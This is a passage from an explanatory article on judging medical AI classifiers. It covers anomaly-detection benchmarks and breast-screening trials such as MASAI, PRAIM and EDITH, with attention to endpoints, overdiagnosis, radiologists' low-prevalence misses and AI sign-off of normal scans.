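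The liver result may reflect differences between scan collections as well as tumours. The normal training scans came from one collection, while all the test scans, with and without tumours, came from another. Any difference in scanners or patients could make healthy test livers look anomalous too.

Bao and colleagues also tested how well PatchCore identified abnormal pixels in the liver scans. Its AUROC was excellent, at 0.964, but its Dice score, which is the F1 score applied to pixels, was only about 0.10 at a threshold of 0.5. Most of each image is black background, and these easy pixels raise AUROC just as adding very healthy people to a test set does.

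Gutbrod and colleagues sort unfamiliar images by how much they differ from the training data. For a network that detects Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI, their "near" cases include brain scans with strokes or tumours, and their "far" cases are scans of the heart and abdomen. Far cases are usually easier to detect. A network that rejects heart scans can catch filing errors but may still miss an unfamiliar brain disease, so results for near and far cases should never be averaged together.

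Even near cases, such as stroke scans from another hospital, may differ in scanner and processing as well as in disease, so a detector could flag them by picking up only the scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore include a third group with familiar diagnoses but altered imaging, such as brain scans from a scanner model that they kept out of training. If a method flags these as often as it flags strokes, it probably isn't detecting the strokes. They also found that results on everyday photographs don't carry over to medical images, so success on photographs is a poor reason to choose a method for a hospital.

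### Tests full of anomalies

Anomalies are much more common in these tests than in the clinic. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), another benchmark, mostly uses equal numbers of normal and abnormal images. *MediCLIP* (2024), a method that adapts a general image-and-text model using as few as four normal images, was tested on a breast-ultrasound set with 101 normal and 647 abnormal images.

The chest X-ray test in BMAD is more extreme. The source collection has 26,684 X-rays, of which 8,851 are normal according to *MedIAnomaly*. Bao and colleagues used 8,000 normal X-rays for training and about 745 for validation, leaving roughly 106 in a test set of 17,194. More than 99% of the test X-rays are therefore abnormal. AUROC doesn't depend on that share, but with so few normal images, its estimate is uncertain by nearly 0.03 in either direction.

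Other measures, such as F1, depend on prevalence. *SQUID* (2021) reports results on 234 normal chest X-rays and 390 with pneumonia. A basic autoencoder, which scores each image by its reconstruction error, had an F1 of 0.772. Flagging every X-ray would give 0.769, and CutPaste, another published method, scored 0.723. At 1% prevalence, flagging every X-ray would give an F1 of about 0.02.

### Choosing the threshold without the answer

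A method can also gain an unfair advantage if its developers use labelled examples of the supposedly unknown disease to tune or select it. *SQUID* tuned its settings on 100 normal X-rays and 100 with pneumonia, the same disease as in the test. *Anatomy-aware Self-supervised Learning for Anomaly Detection in Chest Radiographs* (2022) used a similar set of 200 X-rays to choose the model and set its thresholds. Bao and colleagues chose the best version of each network using validation sets that contained anomalies. No test images leaked into training in these studies, but a clinic facing a truly unknown disease would have no such labelled examples.

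Tuning on one kind of anomaly and testing on another is fairer. Developers can also set the threshold without any anomalies. They choose what share of familiar cases to refer, then find the threshold that refers that share of a held-back set of familiar cases. Gutbrod and colleagues report one measure at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar cases. The table applies that threshold and a stricter one to 10,000 people, 10 of whom have a disease absent from training. The table is again based on bell curves of equal width.

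| Familiar cases accepted | Familiar cases referred | Unfamiliar cases found, AUROC 0.98 | Unfamiliar cases found, AUROC 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 7 of 10 | fewer than 1 of 10 |

Although a clinic can therefore decide in advance how many extra referrals it will accept, it won't know how many unfamiliar cases those referrals will catch, because the classifier's AUROC for a disease it hasn't been tested on could be 0.98, 0.70 or lower.

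## What should count as success in a screening programme?

A classifier can find more disease than doctors without helping any patients. For a patient to benefit, the classifier has to flag a cancer that the doctors would have missed, and a doctor has to take the alarm seriously. Treatment then has to work better than it would have a year or two later. Sensitivity, PPV and net benefit describe only the classifier's part, so researchers also compare whole screening programmes with and without AI.

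Most of the large comparisons come from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, names breast screening and colonoscopy as the two image-reading tasks with the strongest evidence of benefit. In many European breast programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram separately, and a meeting or a third reader settles disagreements. If a finding still looks suspicious, they recall the woman (invite her back for more tests).

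### What a programme can count

| Endpoint | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | Harmless cancers raise it too |
| Recall rate | Women recalled per 1,000 screened | It falls if radiologists overlook more cancers |
| PPV of recall | Share of recalled women who have cancer | It rises if radiologists recall only obvious cases |
| Interval cancer rate | Cancers diagnosed between screens, per 1,000 women screened | It depends on the time between screens and takes years to measure |
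| Stage at diagnosis | How far the cancers have grown or spread | Extra early cancers lower the share of advanced ones without preventing any |
| Deaths | Deaths from the disease | A difference takes a huge trial and many years to show |
| Workload | Scans read, or hours spent reading | The scans that AI removes may be the quick ones |

Most trials report detection rate first because it is available within months. Its main weakness is overdiagnosis, the detection of a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms, either because it grows very slowly or because the woman dies of something else first. The pathologist's diagnosis is correct in these cases, so a central review like the one in the Chinese gastroscopy trial would not remove them. Neither the woman nor her doctors can tell that she doesn't need treatment, so she has surgery or radiotherapy anyway.

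Suppose two radiologists find 50 cancers among 10,000 women, another 18 women have an interval cancer, and the next screening round finds 50 more. A new method finds 64 cancers in the first round. The 14 extra cancers could be of three kinds:

| Without the new method, the 14 cancers would have | Interval cancers | Cancers at the next screen |
|---|---|---|
| Caused symptoms before the next screen | 4 | 50 |
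| Turned up at the next screen | 18 | 36 |
| Never come to light | 18 | 50 |

The detection rate is the same in every row. In the first row, women clearly gain time. In the second, they gain some time, which may or may not matter for treatment. In the third, they are only harmed. A real programme will have a mixture of the three, and telling them apart requires counts of interval cancers and of cancers found at the next screen.

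Counting deaths avoids this problem but makes it almost impossible to compare two ways of reading a mammogram. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report for the Xinhua news agency, quotes University of Cambridge figures that Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, which prevents about 1,300 deaths. That is one death prevented for every 1,600 women screened. If AI made screening a tenth more effective, it would prevent one more death per 16,000 women. Researchers therefore have to rely on earlier endpoints, of which interval cancers are usually the most informative.

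### The Swedish MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI in a breast-screening programme. A commercial program scored each mammogram for risk, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. One radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones. The program also helped the radiologists interpret the images. High risk meant a score of 10 on a scale from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

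The trial enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports final groups of 53,043 women with AI and 52,872 without. Sweden invites most women for screening every 18 to 24 months.

The researchers published the results in stages. The first analysis covered 80,033 women and was mainly a check that AI did no harm. For that analysis, *Augmentation or erosion* reports detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.052). The recall rates in the table below come from the same analysis, but the detection rates come from the full trial, as reported in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading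 for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Recall rate | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI also cut the number of readings by 44%, from 2 per scan to about 1.12, so roughly one scan in eight had a second reading. Radiologists found 29% more cancers with a little over half the readings, and recalled few extra healthy women. This is an excellent result by the standards of medical AI, and it comes from a randomised comparison in an ordinary screening population.

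The expert panel also points to a gain of 6.7 percentage points in sensitivity, with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates in the table give about 80% with AI and 74% without. But if AI had prevented no interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from the extra detections, and that part would be just as large if all the extra cancers were harmless.

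Per 10,000 women, AI found 14 more cancers at screening, and about 2 fewer women had an interval cancer. The other 12 or so cancers would have appeared later or not at all. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Slow-growing cancers that would never have mattered can also fit that description, so the panel is too confident in reading it as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. If AI mostly found dangerous cancers sooner, the AI group should have fewer cancers at its next screen.

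### What a non-inferiority result shows

MASAI mainly tested whether AI led to more interval cancers. A non-inferiority trial sets a margin in advance, which is the largest worsening its designers will accept. The new method is non-inferior if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of that margin.

The published rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. For two such counts, $a$ and $b$, in groups of nearly equal size, the 95% interval for the ratio of the rates is approximately:

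$$\frac{a}{b}\times e^{\pm1.96\sqrt{1/a+1/b}}$$

This gives a ratio of 0.88, with an interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from about 6 fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women to about 3 more. It rules out a large increase but does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 40% of the time. A trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of showing a true reduction of 12%.

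AusDoc's headline nevertheless presents the 12% reduction as established. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) makes a worse error by saying that AI reduced the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%, when the trial found more cancers with AI. HealthDay's headline is correct. AusDoc and AJMC made the reverse of the mistake that some readers made with the gastroscopy trial, when they took an inconclusive result as proof of no benefit.

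Whether 1.18 is good enough depends on the margin, which is a judgement about harm. With a margin of 10%, the same data would have failed the test. A programme might reasonably accept some uncertainty in exchange for 44% fewer readings, and it has more reason to if it is short of radiologists and women are waiting for results.

The result also applies only to the method the trial tested, in which at least one radiologist read every scan, so it is not evidence for leaving scans unread. AJMC likewise describes the trial as evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' workload without replacing them.

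### Germany's PRAIM study

Randomised trials often take place at a few well-prepared centres. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) instead studied AI in everyday use at 12 German sites. Their study, PRAIM, covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists.

The AI program, Vara, tagged the least suspicious 57% of scans as "normal" in the radiologists' work list. It also provided what its makers call a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. A radiologist first read each of these scans without help. If the radiologist called it unsuspicious, the program showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

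For each scan, each of the two radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer, so women were not assigned to AI at random. A scan counted in the AI group if at least one of the radiologists used the viewer. During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists read the scans tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. One reason was that, for part of the study, the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once. The switching put a disproportionate number of low-risk women in the AI group, and the researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan.

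They replaced it with overlap weighting. For each scan, a model estimates the probability $e$ that it would be in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the program tagged it as normal. Scans in the AI group get a weight of $1-e$, and scans in the control group get $e$. Scans that had a similar chance of being in either group count most, and those that were almost certain to be in one group count very little.

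| | AI, unadjusted | Control, unadjusted | AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| PPV of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The adjusted detection rate is 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). But the adjustment also reverses the results for recalls and PPV. The AI group had 16% more recalls and a lower PPV before adjustment, but slightly fewer recalls and a higher PPV after it. The AI group's surplus of low-risk women can't explain this reversal, because it should have lowered the group's unadjusted recall rate. More likely, the radiologists who used AI most often also recalled more women whatever software they used.

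Eisemann and colleagues showed in a simulation that their method could recover the right answer despite the radiologists' habit. When they applied it to a pretend intervention, they found almost no effect, as they should have. The gain in detection also resembles MASAI's, which makes it more believable. The claim about recalls has weaker support, because it depends on the analysis having accounted for every relevant difference among the radiologists and among the scans they chose.

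PRAIM also gives clearer reason for concern about overdiagnosis. Of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Only some DCIS becomes invasive. Detection of DCIS rose by 68%, while detection of invasive cancer rose by 8% (interval −4% to 21%). Among invasive cancers, the AI group had 30% more of the least aggressive grade and 29% fewer of the most aggressive.

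That last figure isn't good news, because a program that reads today's mammogram can't change the grade of a tumour that is already there. Either the AI group had fewer aggressive tumours to begin with or its screening missed more of them, and the interval (1% to 48% fewer) doesn't rule out chance. A fall in aggressive cancers would be encouraging among interval cancers or at the next screen. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look at both after two to three years of follow-up. They already call for urgent efforts to put AI into screening guidelines, which seems early because they haven't yet counted interval cancers.

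### The English trial

On 23 November 2026, researchers launched a larger randomised trial in England called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and include nearly 700,000 women over three years. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a planned enrolment of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. All women who attend take part unless they opt out.

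The trial assigns whole clinic days, rather than individual women, to one of three arms:

| Arm | Who reads the scan |
|---|---|
| Control | Two human experts |
| AI as second reader | One human expert, then AI |
| AI triage | AI first, then one expert if the risk is low and two if it is high |

In the triage arm, the experts can see the AI's result while they read, and scans with a very high score always go to arbitration, where further experts decide. At least one person reads every scan in all three arms. Each centre uses one AI product, chosen at random from the approved ones, so the trial will test a policy of using AI more than it tests any single program. If the AI can't read a mammogram, for example because of breast implants, two experts read it, but the woman still counts in her original arm, so the result will rightly include the AI's failures.

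Earlier studies suggest that the second-reader arm has a reasonable chance of success. Eisemann and colleagues cite ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the study of Google's system on NHS mammograms, estimated by simulation that replacing the second reader with AI would raise detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%.

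EDITH has two main endpoints, cancer detection and recalls. The trial team would consider one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women a meaningful gain. AI will count as non-inferior on recalls if it causes no more than two extra per 1,000 women, a limit the team set after consulting patients and the public. This is stricter than PRAIM's 10% margin, which came to almost four extra recalls per 1,000.

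Read literally, the registry entry sets a detection target that would require an observed gain of about 1.5 cancers per 1,000 women, slightly more than MASAI's 1.4. The entry defines the hypothesis to be rejected as a difference of less than one per 1,000. With 220,000 women per arm and a detection rate near 7.5 per 1,000, the confidence interval would extend about 0.5 per 1,000 either side of the observed difference, or a little more once the analysis allows for clinic days. An observed gain of about 0.5 per 1,000 would be enough to show that AI finds more cancers.

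The main analysis will come before anyone has counted the interval cancers. These are a secondary endpoint, along with the cancers found at the next screen three years later, the size and grade of tumours, workload, cost and differences between groups of women. The University of Warwick's *EDITH*, the trial team's summary, says that follow-up will continue for four years after each woman's screening episode closes. If about 3 in 1,000 women had an interval cancer within three years, each arm would have about 660, enough for a good chance of detecting a 15% fall. Researchers could then use EDITH to answer the question that MASAI was too small to settle.

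According to Zhang, the NHS will change its screening process only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as current practice. The first results can't fully establish this, because detection and recall rates don't show which cancers the AI arms missed. The shortage of radiologists will create pressure to act on these results anyway. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

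### Counting failures of early detection

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI uses an endpoint that detecting harmless cancers can't improve. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how an AI tool scored the mammograms of women whom radiologists had already cleared. The researchers invited the women with the highest 6.9% of scores and randomly gave half of the volunteers an additional MRI scan.

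The main endpoint is the share of women who, within 27 months of the original mammogram, have at least one of the following:

- an interval cancer
- an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm
- a cancer that has reached the lymph nodes

Each of these is a failure of early detection. MRI reduces the number of failures if it finds dangerous cancers in time. Finding many tiny cancers that would never have grown raises the detection rate but leaves the number of failures unchanged. Twenty-seven months is long enough to include the next screen in a two-year programme, so the endpoint also counts cancers that grew large without causing symptoms.

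The measure counts a small interval cancer that surgeons can easily remove the same as one that has spread to the lymph nodes, and it includes a 16 mm tumour but not a 14 mm one. Researchers should therefore also report its three parts separately. Even so, the number of advanced cancers per 1,000 women screened is a better guide to benefit than the number of cancers found, and EDITH could calculate something similar from the data it plans to collect.

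### People miss what they seldom see

AI changes screening only through the people who use it, and people search poorly for rare things, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people looked for targets in a series of pictures. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Screening is an extreme case, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

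Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested expert radiologists on the same mammograms when cancer was rare and when it was common. Over nine months, they added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the scans showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session.

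Psychologists offer two explanations for why people miss targets more often when they are rare. People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner, and they want stronger evidence before reporting one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce it, including making people slow down and having them work in pairs. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling people how they had done, but this also raised false alarms.

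Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, note that computer prompts help when they are right but lead people to rely on them too much. People using prompts are more likely than unaided people to miss a cancer the computer overlooks, and to raise a false alarm when it marks healthy tissue. In experiments reported in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, strong warnings about such errors reduced false alarms. They reduced misses only when half the images showed cancer, so they would not help reduce misses in screening, where cancer is rare.

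The timing of the prompts matters more. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared showing prompts with the mammogram to showing them only after people had searched it themselves. Searching first reduced misses without adding false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the prompts, few chose to. PRAIM's safety net and EDITH's second-reader arm both show the AI's result after the reader has searched. EDITH's triage arm shows it first, so comparing EDITH's two arms may reveal whether this laboratory finding holds for experts at work.

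Radiologists may also dismiss correct alarms. In PRAIM, the safety net showed 2,233 alerts and radiologists accepted 1,077, just under half. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of those recalls found cancer, far above the usual rate. This suggests radiologists chose well among the alerts. But nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts they rejected had cancer, because most had no further tests. Eisemann and colleagues single out this group for follow-up.

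This is a problem for reader studies, in which radiologists interpret an enriched test set with and without AI. Enrichment changes a radiologist's sensitivity, though not a classifier's. In the study by Evans and colleagues, sensitivity was 88% with enrichment and 70% in normal work, and reweighting the results to 1% prevalence would not remove that difference. Enrichment also changes how much radiologists trust the AI's alarms, because far more of them are correct in an enriched set, and reweighting would not correct for that either.

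Reader studies therefore can't predict how much AI will help in a clinic, and they could overestimate or underestimate the benefit. Radiologists miss more cancers when prevalence is low, which leaves more for AI to catch, but they may also ignore more of its alarms. The European Society of Breast Imaging's practice recommendations report that AI had a higher pooled AUROC than radiologists in reader studies of ordinary mammograms (0.87 against 0.81), but that the two performed about equally on consecutive screening cohorts. The low-prevalence effect can't easily explain that pattern, since it should make radiologists look worse in the clinic. But AUROC partly hides the effect, because a reader who becomes more reluctant to report cancer may still rank the scans in the same order. Radiologists in the clinic also have advantages that reader studies often remove, such as earlier mammograms, and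 their own decisions determine which cancers get confirmed.

### Scans that nobody reads

AI triage makes cancer even rarer in part of the workload. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in one in 160 women overall, but in only one in 5,800 of those whose scans the program tagged as normal. The AI viewer could list these scans together for fast reading, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on each. If rarity makes people miss cancers, a radiologist's check of these scans is probably less reliable than the same radiologist's reading of unsorted ones.

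In PRAIM, the program's "normal" tag may have made radiologists less watchful. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the program classified as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. In the AI group, they found 20 among 154,891, or 0.13 per 1,000. However, the difference is barely significant, the groups were not randomised, and radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women, which doesn't fit with simple neglect.

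A programme could go further and let the AI sign off these scans without a reader. The PRAIM figures for both groups together show what radiologists gained by reading them:

| | Tagged normal | All other scans |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 262,055 | 199,763 |
| Recalled | 3,067 | 16,263 |
| Cancers found | 45 | 2,836 |
| PPV of recall | 1.5% | 17.4% |
| Scans read per cancer found | 5,800 | 70 |

Signing off the normal scans would have missed 45 cancers, or 1.6% of those found, and spared 3,022 healthy women a recall, which is 67 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed. Signing off therefore has the higher net benefit for anyone who would not recall a woman with a 1.5% risk of cancer, even before counting the radiologists' time. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these scans, so reading them all once takes about 63 hours per cancer found.

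Eisemann and colleagues modelled this policy and found that, with the normal scans unread, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and its recall rate 15% lower. They put the saving at 56.7% of the reading workload, but the saving in time would be closer to 43% because normal scans are quicker to read.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that applied a commercial program to 30,724 past examinations. Sending only the high-risk scans to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* modelled what would happen if AI made every decision. AI alone missed 85 cancers, compared with 144 for conventional double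 reading, but it raised 4,097 false alarms and cost more. AI that assisted radiologists was better value.

Even losses of 1.6% or 2.7% add up in a national programme. If Britain's 2.1 million annual screens had the same results as PRAIM's, sign-off would lose about 200 cancers a year and avoid about 14,000 false recalls. These figures are rough because British and German radiologists recall women at different rates. The policy's effect also depends on what happens to the lost cancers. Some would appear as interval cancers, some could safely be found at the next screen, and some would never cause harm.

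Both percentages count only cancers that a radiologist found at screening. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed would be missed with or without sign-off, so the policy isn't responsible for them. They still show that a "normal" tag doesn't guarantee that a woman has no cancer.

Negative predictive value would make a poor safety limit, because the "normal" tag was right for 99.98% of women, but random tags would have been right for 99.4%. A better limit is the number of extra cancers missed per 10,000 scans when they are signed off without being read. PRAIM's figure is 1.7, with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 2.3, so even 262,055 scans are too few to show that the rate is below 2. The limit should also distinguish between types of cancer, since missing a fast-growing tumour is far worse than missing a small DCIS.

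No existing trial applies such a limit, because MASAI and EDITH both keep a human reader for every scan. The natural next trial would have radiologists read a random half of the scans that AI classifies as normal, and compare the number of advanced cancers in the two halves over the following years. Until someone runs it, a programme that signs off scans automatically should at least have radiologists read a random sample of those scans and should link all of them to cancer records.

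### What regulators and guidelines ask for

An AI program can be approved for sale on much weaker evidence than the endpoints above require. Vara had the European CE mark before PRAIM began, years before anyone could know its effect on interval cancers. In the United States, most of the FDA summaries that Lin and colleagues reviewed did not give sensitivity and specificity. Screening programmes, rather than the bodies that approve sales, often set the rules about who must read a scan. Germany's binding national guideline requires two radiologists, so it would have to change before AI could sign off normal scans there. Eisemann and colleagues ask for guidelines to define when AI may replace double reading, after weighing the risks, benefits and legal consequences.

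The reporting guidelines STARD 2015 and CONSORT-AI list what researchers should disclose, but neither sets a level of performance that a program must reach. Under STARD 2015, the standard checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should report how they selected participants, how severe the disease was, what other conditions the participants without the disease had, and a full table comparing the test results with the reference standard. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the checklist for randomised trials, they should report which version of the program they used, how people worked with it, how its output affected decisions, and what kinds of errors it made.

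*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a review of AI mistakes in mammography, found that two of six studies counted only cancers found at screening, while the other four added interval cancers over 12 or 24 months. Readers can allow for this difference only if researchers report what they counted. The software version also matters, because Vara went through ten updates during PRAIM, three of which changed the AI models, so the published result is an average over several versions.

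A programme also has to keep checking a system after adopting it. When researchers ran Google's system on 9,266 new cases at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect care, the scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed recalibration. As part of the EDITH trial, researchers plan to develop a monitoring method for national use. In Germany, Vara's manufacturer monitored the system's predictions throughout PRAIM, as the rules for medical devices on the market require, but a manufacturer will not learn which women later developed cancer unless the screening programme supplies those records.
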